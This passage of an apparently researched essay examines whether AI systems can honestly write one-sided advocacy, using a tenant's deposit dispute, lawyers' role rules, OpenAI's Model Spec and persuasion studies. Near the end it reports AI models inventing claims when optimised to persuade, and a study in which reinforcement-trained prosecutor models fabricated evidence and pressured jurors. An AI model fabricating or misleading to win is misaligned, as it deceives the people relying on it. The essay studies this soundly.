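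A more plausible version rules out text that is likely to leave any reader with a false belief about something that matters to their decision. The tenant's landlord charged for the burn and received the late objection, so a letter that mentions neither conceals nothing from him. The tenant in the reversed case doesn't know that the cleaning charge survives the missed deadline, and the landlord exploits this in the letter. An AI following this version would write the tenant's letter but would write the landlord's only with a correction, although both are advocacy. Lawyers' rules are less sensitive to the reader's position, as ISBA's opinion on the undisclosed agreement showed.

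### A general standard of truthfulness

Evans and colleagues, writing when GPT-3 was a leading language model, distinguish honesty, which means stating only what one believes, from truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements whatever one believes. They base their standard on truthfulness, partly because it is hard to establish what an AI believes. They also worry that training could reward a system for sincerely believing a convenient falsehood.

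Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI could feasibly have recognised this at the time. In one of their examples, an AI that sells hats claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one band of it. Evaluators could call the claim negligent if nearly all similar AI systems would have answered more truthfully. Evans and colleagues think that society can hold AI to a higher standard than people, partly because an AI's right to lie may matter less than a person's.

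An invented statute in the tenant's letter would normally break this rule, but a one-sided letter containing only true sentences would not. Evans and colleagues propose to enforce "narrow" truthfulness, which almost never requires a system to volunteer information. They would also like AI to be "broadly" truthful, which includes not using true statements to mislead, but they consider that idea too vague for a precise standard. The landlord's sentence about the seven days passes the narrow test and probably fails the broad one. Supporters of a single standard must therefore choose between a narrow one, which is easier for outsiders to check but permits most of what troubles critics of advocacy, and a broad one, which covers misleading omissions but leaves much more to judgment.

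Evans and colleagues suggest that users may want different standards of truthfulness for different subjects, such as legal information and television recommendations. Varying the standard by subject would not by itself allow an AI to be less truthful about the law when it is arguing a side.

Evans and colleagues also consider speech that is not meant literally. If an AI announces that it is about to tell a story, the sentences that follow are not false in context. The announcement covers only what the audience would expect it to cover, so it would not normally excuse a falsehood a week later. Other falsehoods, such as those used in undercover police work, succeed only if the listener is unaware of them. For these, Evans and colleagues suggest that the AI could decline to comment, or that society could allow a few tightly controlled exceptions. The AI might then have to be truthful about when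 it may say false things, which they call "meta-truthfulness".

A similar approach could work for requested arguments. A line such as "This is the case for your side only" would explain the slant of the letter, but it would not apply to the AI's answer when the tenant next asks whether to sue. However, such a label disappears when the tenant copies the text into an email, and the recipient then has to recognise without help that it is one-sided. The tenant also learns from the label that something is missing, but not what.

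### Asking for the other side

The main reply to the one-standard view is that a user can get the missing opponent's case with one more message for almost nothing, whereas a second lawyer would charge a fee. Evans and colleagues rely on a similar remedy. They accept that a system could cherry-pick evidence while saying nothing false, and they expect users to reduce the bias by asking follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change the user's mind.

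This is a good reply for people who do ask. The tenant doesn't need to have heard of the seven-day rule to ask what the landlord would say. But this is still not as good as having two opposing lawyers, because the AI argues both sides from the same information. It has the tenant's photographs but not the landlord's, and if it overlooked a court decision when writing the first letter, it may overlook it again in the second.

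The reply holds only if users suspect that the other side has a case worth hearing, and ask about it before they act. A tenant who is sure the whole deduction was unfair has little reason to ask, and may need the answer most. By the time the landlord responds, the tenant may already have turned down a reasonable offer or paid a court fee.

The AI should also include the other side's argument because producing it takes very little effort. It can show a tenant the landlord's best points without waiting for a request. A human advocate might leave them out to avoid extra fees, or because arguing the opponent's case would be disloyal, but neither reason justifies an AI withholding them from its own user.

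The remaining problem is that caveats take up the reader's attention. Evans and colleagues discuss the risk that caveats will surround every AI statement and become like terms of service, which almost all customers ignore. The AI should therefore volunteer only points that could change the reader's decision, and keep them brief. For the tenant, two sentences on the burn mark and the late objection would be enough. The AI could then offer to write out the landlord's full reply. A student preparing one side of a practice debate would not need such a note, because the student doesn't have to decide who is right.

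## The case for giving each role to a separate speaker

Someone can accept one-sided letters, frank advice and balanced summaries as honest work and still object to one speaker producing all three. The objection is that when a speaker changes roles, listeners may misread what they are hearing, and the speaker may carry something over from the earlier role. American lawyers already have to keep certain roles apart, and arbitrators have long argued about whether one person can hold two of them.

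### Rules that keep roles apart

Under Rule 3.7, a lawyer generally cannot act as advocate at a trial where that lawyer is likely to be a necessary witness. According to the comments in Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.7. Lawyer as witness*, a witness testifies from personal knowledge, while an advocate comments on evidence that others have given. If one person does both, listeners may not know whether to take a statement "as proof or as an analysis of the proof". An AI that has seen the tenant's photographs can cause the same confusion when it writes "the photographs show a clean kitchen", because it could be describing the pictures or arguing from them.

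The rule has exceptions, such as when the testimony is uncontested or when losing the lawyer would cause the client substantial hardship. Otherwise, the advocate and the witness must be different people, but they can normally belong to the same firm, because the tribunal is unlikely to be misled when one lawyer argues the case and a colleague testifies.

Rule 3.4(e), as printed in Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.4 Fairness to Opposing Party and Counsel*, forbids lawyers at trial to vouch for disputed facts, unless they are testifying, or to give a personal opinion on who deserves to win or which witness is credible. The ABA's earlier code, which the University of Houston Law Center reproduces, gave two reasons. Facts that a lawyer knows should reach the court as sworn testimony, and if lawyers could vouch for some clients, a court might hold their silence against the others. The second reason applies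 strongly to a chatbot that writes for many people. If it added "I believe this tenant" to the letters it found convincing, landlords would soon doubt the tenants whose letters lacked that line.

Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.12. Former judge, arbitrator, mediator, or other third-party neutral* bars a lawyer who has served as a judge, arbitrator or mediator in a dispute from later representing anyone in the same matter unless all the parties consent in writing. The lawyer's colleagues may take the case only if their firm screens that lawyer from the work, gives that lawyer no part of the fee and promptly notifies the parties.

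Rule 3.7 requires no such screen because it deals mainly with confusion among listeners, and a jury can easily tell two colleagues apart. Rule 1.12 has to control what the new speaker knows, because nobody outside the firm can see whether a former mediator has told a colleague what the other side said in confidence. An AI that changes roles can raise either problem, and a design that solves one may do nothing about the other.

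### One person as mediator and then arbitrator

In "med-arb", one person tries to mediate a dispute and, if that fails, becomes its arbitrator, who hears both sides and makes a binding decision. Lon Fuller, who defended partisan advocacy in his 1958 report with Randall, opposed this combination in *Collective Bargaining and the Arbitrator* (1962). He thought the two jobs had "distinct moralities". A mediator needs private talks to find a deal in which each side gives up what it values less, but such talks are generally improper for an arbitrator because the absent party can't answer what was said. A mediator who becomes the arbitrator must look at the facts "as if he had previously known nothing about them", and Fuller doubted that many people could.

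Stipanowich (2021), in *Arbitration, Mediation, and Mixed Modes*, collects later objections to letting a mediator also arbitrate. Parties may hide things from a mediator who might end up judging them, or may try to win that person over. He also describes a subcontractor whose team took a mediator's private remarks as strong support and so agreed to let the mediator arbitrate. The subcontractor was about to merge, and the merging firms listed the expected award as an asset on their balance sheet. The arbitrator ruled against the subcontractor, relying partly on information its team had shared in private.

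Experience with dual roles has been better than these stories suggest. In a 2014 survey that Stipanowich reports, 50 of 74 experienced mediators who had played both roles called the experience generally satisfactory, and 11 called it generally unsatisfactory. The survey did not ask the people whose cases they decided.

In *Third-Party Intervention*, McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987) randomly assigned disputants at a community mediation centre to mediation alone, mediation followed if necessary by arbitration by the same person, or mediation followed if necessary by arbitration by a new person. Disputants whose mediator might later decide the case did more problem solving and were less hostile than those given mediation alone. Those who might face a new arbitrator fell in between. This is an advantage of combining the roles, but it probably came from the mediator's power to decide, which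 an AI advising a tenant doesn't have. The experiment also compared behaviour during mediation, so it can't settle Fuller's worry about the decision afterwards.

Professional bodies increasingly allow a mediator to become the arbitrator in the same dispute, with conditions. The American Arbitration Association's *Single-Neutral Dual-Role Processes* says the association has dropped an old warning against this practice, known as med-arb, from its guide. It also quotes a July 2025 procedure from CPR, another dispute-resolution body, which allows the change only if all parties ask for it in writing, give informed consent, and seem sophisticated enough to understand the risks. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Switching hats* (2024) says Australian legislation requires a second written consent after the mediation ends, and requires the arbitrator to disclose any confidential information from the mediation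 that is material to the arbitration. A chatbot moves from arguing a side in a letter to giving advice without stopping for consent, and many of its users have never thought about the difference between the two roles.

### A fresh conversation for advice

The simplest way to keep the letter from influencing an AI's advice is to have the AI answer the question about suing in a new conversation that doesn't contain the letter. *AMEL* (2026) found that models' judgments drift toward their own earlier answers within a conversation, and a new conversation removes those answers.

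The evidence that this improves a model's judgment is mixed. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Each review's score combined how many errors the model found with how many of its complaints were correct. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the fresh session could easily be due to chance. In both the fresh and original sessions, the model caught only about a fifth of the planted omissions.

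Omissions are the main problem with a one-sided letter, and a fresh reader may be less likely to notice them. Suppose the tenant opens a new chat, pastes in the demand letter and asks whether to sue. The letter disputes the worktop charge and mentions neither the burn mark nor the late objection. An AI that relied on it alone could tell the tenant that they have a good claim to all $1,200. In the old conversation, the AI at least had the facts. A careful AI in the new chat would ask when the landlord's list arrived and when the tenant replied, but the tenant would then have to supply the facts again.

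It is better to remove only part of the conversation history than all of it. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had four models answer later messages in real conversations with different parts of the history removed. Deleting the whole history made the answers much worse. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality slightly, and replacing each of the AI's replies with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping them in full.

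For the deposit dispute, this suggests giving the advisor the tenant's messages and photographs, which show the burn mark and the mailing date, but not the demand letter. A summary of the letter could safely include "the assistant drafted a demand letter at the tenant's request", but "the assistant explained why the tenant is owed $1,200" would present the argument as a finding.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes a working system of this kind. Before the AI answers, a separate analyser uses only the user's messages to work out what the user wants. It then checks the AI's earlier work against that. When the analyser could also see the AI's replies during the first step, accuracy on mathematics and coding tasks was lower than when the whole conversation was left in place.

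Even a well-screened advisor still hears the story only from the tenant.

### A separate model or agent for each role

A company could also have one AI agent write the letter and another answer the question about suing, each with its own name and instructions. Rule 3.7 allows a similar split, in which one lawyer argues a case and a colleague testifies. The drafting agent would never give its own opinion, so the tenant could not mistake its arguments for one.

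Using separate agents takes more computing and adds a handover at which information can get lost. Each agent may also leave the bad news to the other. The drafter could treat the missed deadline as the advisor's job while the advisor waits for a question, so neither would tell a tenant who takes the letter and asks nothing else. To prevent this, the drafter would need its own duty to warn the tenant, or the system would have to consult the advisor before releasing the letter.

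Separate agents built on the same model will also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly classes ordinary cleaning as damage under Michigan law. The drafter would leave out the tenant's best point, the advisor would say there was nothing worth suing for, and the tenant would think two experts agreed.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture, but also when they were more accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated that ten AI judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The overlap was greater among the most accurate models they tested, including models from different providers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that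 a panel of nine models was worth roughly two independent votes. The models in the last two studies were judging answers rather than giving advice, so the exact figures may not carry over. But a tenant who wants to check the law would probably do better with a link to the Michigan statute than with a second chatbot.

Separate agents are most useful when someone has confided in a neutral party. If the tenant and the landlord had first used one AI to try to settle, the landlord might have told it privately that he would pay $700 to avoid court. If the talks then failed and the tenant asked the same AI for a demand letter, it could use that figure to decide how much to demand. Rule 1.12 would bar a human mediator from writing that letter without the landlord's consent. Giving the letter to a separate agent with no access to the landlord's messages would offer him similar protection. In the original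 example the landlord has confided nothing, so this reason for separation doesn't apply.

### A visible marker at each change of role

The simplest design keeps one AI and one conversation, and labels each text with a heading: "Letter arguing your side", "My assessment" or "Account of both sides". This addresses the concern behind Rule 3.7, provided users notice and understand the headings. But the headings don't stop what the AI has already written from influencing its later answers. If drafting the letter has biased its judgment, the heading "My assessment" will make the biased answer more persuasive.

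Markers also require the AI to decide which role a message calls for, and people don't always make that clear. The tenant might ask halfway through the draft, "Can I say I'm owed the lot?" They could be asking about the wording or the law, and the AI should answer both questions.

The flatmate sees only the last text, which is headed as an account of both sides, and cannot know that the same AI wrote the tenant's demand letter a few minutes earlier. Rule 1.12 requires a firm to notify the parties of a colleague's earlier role, and a line such as "This AI also drafted a letter for the tenant" could do the same here. A human mediator with that history would have further duties to the parties.

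### Why lawyers may both advise and argue

None of these rules stops a lawyer from advising the client whose case they are arguing, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use the rules to separate an AI's advice from its advocacy. The ABA's earlier code, as the University of Houston Law Center reproduces it, expressly let one lawyer fill both roles "simultaneously". Under another paragraph, loyalty to a client does not oblige a lawyer to adopt a personal viewpoint that favours the client. Rules 3.4(e) and 3.7 apply at trial and chiefly protect the court and the opponent, and Rule 1.12 protects people who relied on a neutral. A client who gets both a letter arguing their case and an opinion on it from one lawyer is neither that lawyer's opponent nor someone relying on a neutral, because the lawyer is on the client's side throughout.

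An advisor who has also written the tenant's letter may give better advice, because trying to write the strongest letter shows where the case is weak. The writer had to word the worktop paragraph carefully and could not claim that the tenant objected in time. An advisor who has never tried to make the case may misjudge how well it would stand up to a reply.

But an advisor can learn the arguments by reading the letter, without having written it. Song cites work by Tsui (2026) in which language models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors when the text appeared to come from someone else. Tsui tested 14 open-source models that don't reason at length before answering, so newer systems may do better. If the effect persists, the advisor should receive the tenant's messages and the letter, with the letter presented as a document to assess. The advisor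 would then keep most of the benefit of knowing the arguments. A separate advisor would be unnecessary if an AI can argue a side without its later advice shifting, as lawyers are supposed to, which experiments can test.

Arbitrators have another safeguard, which works with a single speaker. The American Arbitration Association describes an arrangement in which the neutral hears the whole case, signs a decision and seals it in an envelope before starting to mediate. The envelope stays sealed unless the mediation fails. An AI could likewise write its assessment before it drafts the letter, so that the letter cannot influence the assessment. It could then give the tenant both together and return to the assessment when the tenant asks about suing.

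New facts could make the assessment out of date. If the tenant found a photograph from move-in day showing the same burn, the $800 for the worktop might be recoverable after all. The AI would then have to say what had changed its estimate, and the tenant could see whether it was the photograph or just the letter's rhetoric. Writing the assessment first might make the letter more timid, but the tenant can notice a timid letter much more easily than biased advice, and can ask for a stronger letter.

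## How OpenAI's published rules treat argument, advice and explanation

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. The version dated October 27, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) combines parts of two of the three views. A model may write a one-sided argument when someone asks for one, as the role view allows, but a general rule against misleading people applies by default to every task, as the one-standard view requires. The idea of separate speakers hardly appears, because one assistant handles every task.

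These are one developer's rules, and other companies may have different ones. Some of the October 2025 wording analysed below may also be out of date, because OpenAI has since revised the rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, questions that rest on false premises, and models' capabilities and limits. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records a larger revision on October 29, 2026, which reorganised the guidance around five values, changed some defaults and dropped most of the detailed advice on style. Models also don't always follow the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec partly a target, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests of how well models meet it.

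### Who can lift which rule

OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override a root rule. Below that level, a developer (a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models) outranks the people who use the product. Rules at developer or user level are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. Context can also override a guideline, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate doesn't have to add that swearing is fine.

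| Rule | Level | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue no goals of its own | Root | Nobody |
| Inform users about legal, medical and financial matters without giving definitive advice | Developer | The developer, explicitly |
| Take an objective point of view | User | The developer or the user, explicitly |
| Argue any side of a question on request | User | The developer or the user, explicitly |
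| Do not lie or mislead | User | The developer or the user, explicitly |
| Point out when a request may conflict with the user's long-term goals | Guideline | The developer or the user, explicitly or through context |

OpenAI can also change anything below root level through its own messages to the model. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI says people need to be able to rely on the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. These "shouldn't quietly drift", so anyone who wants something different has to ask for it openly.

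Oddly, this ranking lets a tenant using ChatGPT lift the rule against misleading people by explicit instruction, but not the limit on legal advice, which is one level higher. A lawyer, by contrast, must give the client candid advice and cannot lie to the landlord, even with the client's permission.

### Arguing a side

OpenAI's rules say the model should act much like a neutral explainer when nobody has asked it to take a side. It should follow the best evidence on factual questions and present the strongest arguments for each position on contested ones, giving each position space in proportion to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence for it is. The model must also never steer users toward an agenda of its own, including by concealing relevant facts or using selective emphasis.

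A demand letter also depends on selective emphasis. These rules allow this because the agenda is the user's. Markovits gives roughly the same justification for lawyers who keep their own judgment out of a client's case. But a rule about agendas does little to prevent unintended bias. If an AI's advice favored the tenant merely because it had just written the tenant's letter, the AI would not be pursuing an agenda. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, or flattering and agreeing with users, comes closer to preventing this bias, because it forbids changing the facts in an answer to suit how a user phrases the question.

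OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented an earlier version of the Spec as a commitment to people's freedom to explore and debate ideas. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. The reply OpenAI approves starts arguing at once, without a caveat, and states as fact that low buildings foster stronger community bonds. The rejected reply refuses and argues against height limits instead. So the model may not replace the argument with its own objections, but the example doesn't settle whether it may add a line about them afterwards.

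Another user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved reply begins with a caveat that his leadership could be called effective but not necessarily good, since his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. OpenAI does not explain why this argument needs a caveat and the one about height limits doesn't. It probably classes the request as one to argue for "a violent extremist", and a root rule forbids praise for extremist agendas that promote violence. If so, the caveat is mainly there to avoid glorifying Stalin, not to inform the reader. Most people who ask for this argument already know about the deaths. They probably know less about the effects of height limits, so a caveat would have told them more there.

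In a third example, a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind, and the approved reply argues for taxes. The user is both reading the argument and deciding what to believe, so the one-standard view would treat the reply as advice and require the main points on the other side. OpenAI allows the reply without them because the user asked for the argument.

OpenAI is stricter about political persuasion aimed at particular people or groups. If a father of two daughters asks the model to talk him out of voting for a candidate, the model should give him relevant information and general arguments, but not arguments tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could get tailored persuasion by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

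### Omissions inside a requested argument

OpenAI's "Do not lie" rule covers both making false statements and deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". In Evans and colleagues' terms, this is a broad standard of truthfulness. OpenAI specifies that nobody can override it implicitly.

It is unclear whether asking for an argument lifts the ban on misleading omissions. A tenant who asks for the strongest possible letter has explicitly asked for one side, but hasn't asked the AI to hide the seven-day rule. On a strict reading, the ban still applies and the AI must mention the rule somewhere. On a looser reading, asking for one side is an explicit instruction to leave out the other. The building-height reply, which mentions no objections, fits the looser reading. OpenAI doesn't choose between the two, and the Spec has no rule on which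 facts a requested argument may omit.

The wording suggests an answer, because the test for an omission is its effect on the user's understanding. Someone who asks for an argument about building heights knows that the other side has a case, so leaving that case out conceals little. But the tenant doesn't know that the deadline exists, so the AI should mention it, which it can do in a note beside the letter. Under the same rule, the model should also be forthright about its own actions, especially any that a reasonable user might find "surprising or consequential", which surely includes leaving an $800 weakness out of a letter.

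The landlord gets less protection. OpenAI includes third parties among the people a model should not mislead, but it defines omissions only by what the user would want to know. A false statement to the landlord therefore clearly breaks the rule, but an omission that misleads only the landlord may not. The Model Rules treat a lawyer writing to an opponent in roughly the same way. When the landlord is the user, the tenant gets less protection, because the omission clause would not clearly forbid the landlord's misleading letter about the missed deadline.

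Invented facts are easier to classify. In one example, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the approved reply gives an unemployment rate of 2.3% and attributes it to the Ministry of Finance. OpenAI says this isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. A separate rule on accuracy makes the same exception, with creative writing, role-play and counterfactual reasoning as examples. The exception would not cover an invented statute in the tenant's letter. But the test depends only on the user's expectations, and someone who sees the figure in a screenshot of the article may well believe it.

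The case is harder if the tenant tells the AI to write that they objected within seven days. On its face, this explicit instruction lifts the rule against lying. OpenAI does let explicit instructions do this. In one of its examples, a developer tells a chatbot named Fred to say it doesn't know whether it runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply complies. A root rule against helping with illicit behaviour might stop the AI from writing the letter if the lie amounted to fraud, and OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead others may violate its usage policies. The landlord would then depend on rules about crime and misuse, because the honesty rule would no longer protect him.

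### Advice in the form of two arguments

On legal, medical and financial matters, OpenAI wants the model to inform users without giving definitive advice that should come from a licensed professional. In its main example, a user asks whether to buy shares in Acme. The model declines to give direct financial advice in the approved reply, but says that broad index funds suit most people better than individual stocks. It also suggests seeing a professional and offers to write a bull case and a bear case, the arguments for and against expecting the shares to do well. OpenAI rejects a reply that only explains why the model can't advise.

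This user wanted advice and was offered an argument for each side. Fuller and Randall's reasons for having advocates argue opposing sides might also apply to an investor, but their advocates addressed an impartial judge. The investor may have asked because they couldn't tell which side had the stronger argument, and two well-written arguments might not help.

The limit is looser than the Acme example suggests. If a user reports feeling dizzy on standing up, the model may name the typical cause and the symptoms that call for a doctor, but may not say "You have orthostatic hypotension." So a model can say what is probably true of a case like the user's, as long as it doesn't present this as a professional's conclusion. By default, OpenAI also forbids comforting falsehoods. If a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them, the model may not say it is sure she will.

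On this reading, an AI could give the tenant most of the frank estimate that a lawyer would owe under Rule 2.1, and suggest confirming it with a lawyer or a tenants' advice service. OpenAI gives the small claims court process as an example of a topic that deserves a long, detailed answer. But an AI that modeled its answer on the Acme reply might write a case for suing and a case against, and never say what the claim is worth. Experiments are needed to show how candid models are in practice.

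### A view set by the developer

In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. When a user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the approved reply is "No", followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. It says that it generally gives developers broad latitude, but that some forms of intentional deception violate its usage policies.

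This is the weakest part of the compromise. The user asked for an assessment and received an argument somebody else had requested. The role view's excuse for one-sided writing doesn't apply, because this user doesn't know that the answer is one-sided or whose side it presents.

The example doesn't require the model to disclose a political slant, which is also hard to reconcile with a part of the Spec that requires it to disclose a restriction on units. There, a developer tells the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. In the approved reply, the model gives the distance in kilometres and mentions that it can't use miles. OpenAI rejects a reply that switches to kilometres without comment, because it misleads the user. The root rule behind the units example forbids a model from quietly applying hidden instructions in a way that misleads users, unless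 someone has explicitly marked them confidential.

ChatGPT users have more protection than people who use other companies' products built on the same model. In ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to use its system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity, and the Spec tells the model not to let outside customisation introduce biases that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. These commitments don't bind a property company that builds a chatbot for its tenants. If the company told the chatbot to take the landlord's point of view, a tenant who asked "Do I have a claim?" could get the landlord's argument presented as neutral advice. The chatbot still wouldn't be allowed to misstate the law unless the company explicitly lifted that rule as well.

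### Turning from argument to advice

The Spec has no rule for a user who asks for an argument and then for advice. The closest is a general rule that a later message replaces an earlier instruction if it contradicts that instruction or makes it irrelevant by changing the context. If it's unclear whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean toward treating the earlier context as still relevant.

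This is only half right for the tenant, because the photograph and the mailing date should carry over from the letter to the advice, but the instruction to argue one side should not. One of OpenAI's examples makes the problem worse. A frustrated user says they don't want to hear about both sides, and in the approved reply the assistant promises to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. A tenant who said this while working on the letter might then get a slanted answer about whether to sue, when the landlord's side matters most.

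Other provisions favour returning to objectivity when the user asks "Should I sue?" Objectivity is the default, and the question contains no explicit instruction to abandon it. OpenAI also gives the model's own earlier messages no authority, so the letter doesn't count as an instruction to keep arguing. OpenAI could settle the matter by adding a sentence saying that a request to argue a side applies only to the text the user asked for. However, that sentence wouldn't stop the letter from influencing the model's judgment in ways nobody instructed.

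The rules also don't require the model to say when it switches between arguing, advising and explaining. When a user presses it to pick a side, it should add that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's view, and when asked for an opinion, it should present the answer as subjective. A reader can't tell from either statement whether a passage is argument or assessment. OpenAI also discourages excessive disclaimers, which is sensible in general but could lead a model to drop a useful label.

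### The deposit dispute under these rules

The AI may write the tenant's one-sided letter. Two of OpenAI's examples, neither about law, suggest different ways to deliver the warning about the deadline. In one, a user fed up with their job asks for a resignation letter. The approved reply first reminds them that they are saving for a home, and OpenAI rejects a reply that simply writes the letter. In the other, a programmer asks for a small change to code that seems to contain an unrelated bug. The model should make the change and mention the bug alongside it.

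The second approach suits the tenant better. A tenant with a sound claim to $400 shouldn't have to read a warning before getting help, and can still read the note before sending the letter. But OpenAI limits such notes to conversations with a person. If a developer asks for only the changed code, the model should leave the bug alone without comment. A letter-writing website that asked for "only the letter" could therefore leave its customers with no warning about the deadline, unless it gave the model a separate place to put one.

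The answer about suing would follow the rules on regulated advice, and the account for the flatmate would follow the rule on objectivity. That rule gives each side space according to the evidence for it, so the AI shouldn't pretend that the two sides are equally strong on every point. The flatmate still wouldn't learn that the same AI had written the tenant's letter, because OpenAI requires the AI to be forthright about its actions only with the user, and the flatmate is just a reader.

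## Invented facts and omitted counter-evidence in one-sided texts

OpenAI's rules would normally stop an AI from inventing a statute for the tenant's letter, but they don't settle which true facts the letter may leave out. The writer of a one-sided text can mislead readers in at least four ways: making up a fact or source (fabrication), citing a real source for a claim that isn't in it, omitting law that counts against their side (adverse authority), or omitting facts that do (adverse evidence). The two kinds of omission can mislead readers even if every sentence in the text is accurate.

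Lawyers' rules forbid some of these faults and allow others, depending partly on who will read the text.

| Fault | Example in the deposit dispute | Lawyer writing to a court | Lawyer writing to an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Citing a Michigan decision that doesn't exist | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Misstating a real source | Demanding double the deposit under a law that protects only tenants who objected in time | Forbidden | Forbidden |
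| Omitting adverse authority | Leaving out the seven-day rule | Forbidden if the law is controlling and directly adverse, and the other side hasn't cited it | Generally allowed |
| Omitting adverse evidence | Leaving out the burn mark | Generally allowed, unless the other side is absent | Generally allowed |

The bans on fabrication and misstatement apply to what a lawyer knows to be false. That condition is hard to transfer to an AI.

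The double-deposit example also shows that an omission can make a claim false. "You did not sue me within 45 days, so you owe me double" relies on a real Michigan law but leaves out a condition that this tenant failed to meet. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives a similar example, in which someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases but allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer that cites the 30-day limit would be wrong, even though its source exists and is on topic. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore want evaluators to check whether a source supports the claim on the user's facts, in the right jurisdiction and on the right date.

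### More claims and less accuracy

The largest body of evidence on the accuracy of AI advocacy comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. They told 19 language models to argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation. A model with web search then scored 466,769 factual claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

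Accuracy tended to fall when the researchers made the models more persuasive. Of the eight prompts they tried, the most persuasive told the model to focus on facts and evidence. With that prompt, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would persuade best, and used it to choose each reply. For open-source models, this increased the change in participants' opinions by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The most persuasive combinations of methods produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

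The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations made them more accurate without changing how persuasive they were. False claims also didn't seem to be the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

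A later study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found more evidence that the number of claims matters. Newer models competed against ordinary people, elite debaters and professional canvassers. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

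Those figures are correlations across only 13 groups. The researchers also ran an experiment that limited an AI to messages of human length, written at human speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The limits changed more than the number of claims, so the result fits the correlations but doesn't prove that making more claims caused the advantage. The AI models varied widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so an AI advocate can be at least as truthful as a human one.

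These results weaken the defence that requested arguments are acceptable because readers know the text takes a side and can protect themselves. Knowing this may help readers discount the conclusion, but it doesn't help them identify which of the text's 20 facts is wrong. The tenant's landlord is better placed than the participants in these studies to catch a false statement about his own worktop, but not an invented court decision. The tenant is no better placed to catch one, and may be tempted to prefer a letter with ten legal points to one with three.

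### Training a prosecutor to win

Training a model directly on whether it persuades can affect its honesty much more than changing its prompt. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using records of criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They turned 1,221 trials into games, each with a fixed list of evidence, in which one model played the prosecutor and another a juror. The prosecutor had three turns to argue for conviction and was supposed to use only evidence on the list. After each turn, the juror stated how likely it was to convict. The researchers could count any evidence the prosecutor cited as fabricated if it had no basis in the list.

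The prosecutors were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with roughly 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn a high reward. Apart from a small bonus for using the right format, the reward was the change in the juror's probability of conviction. That probability started at 50% in some games and at 10% in others, where the juror was "stubborn".

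Training made the prosecutors much better at winning. Against the stubborn juror, the smaller prosecutor raised the probability of conviction by 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards, while the larger one went from 37 points to 86. But fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps, with at least one in nearly every game against the stubborn juror and in 73% of games against the neutral juror. The models also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more direct pressure on the juror, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

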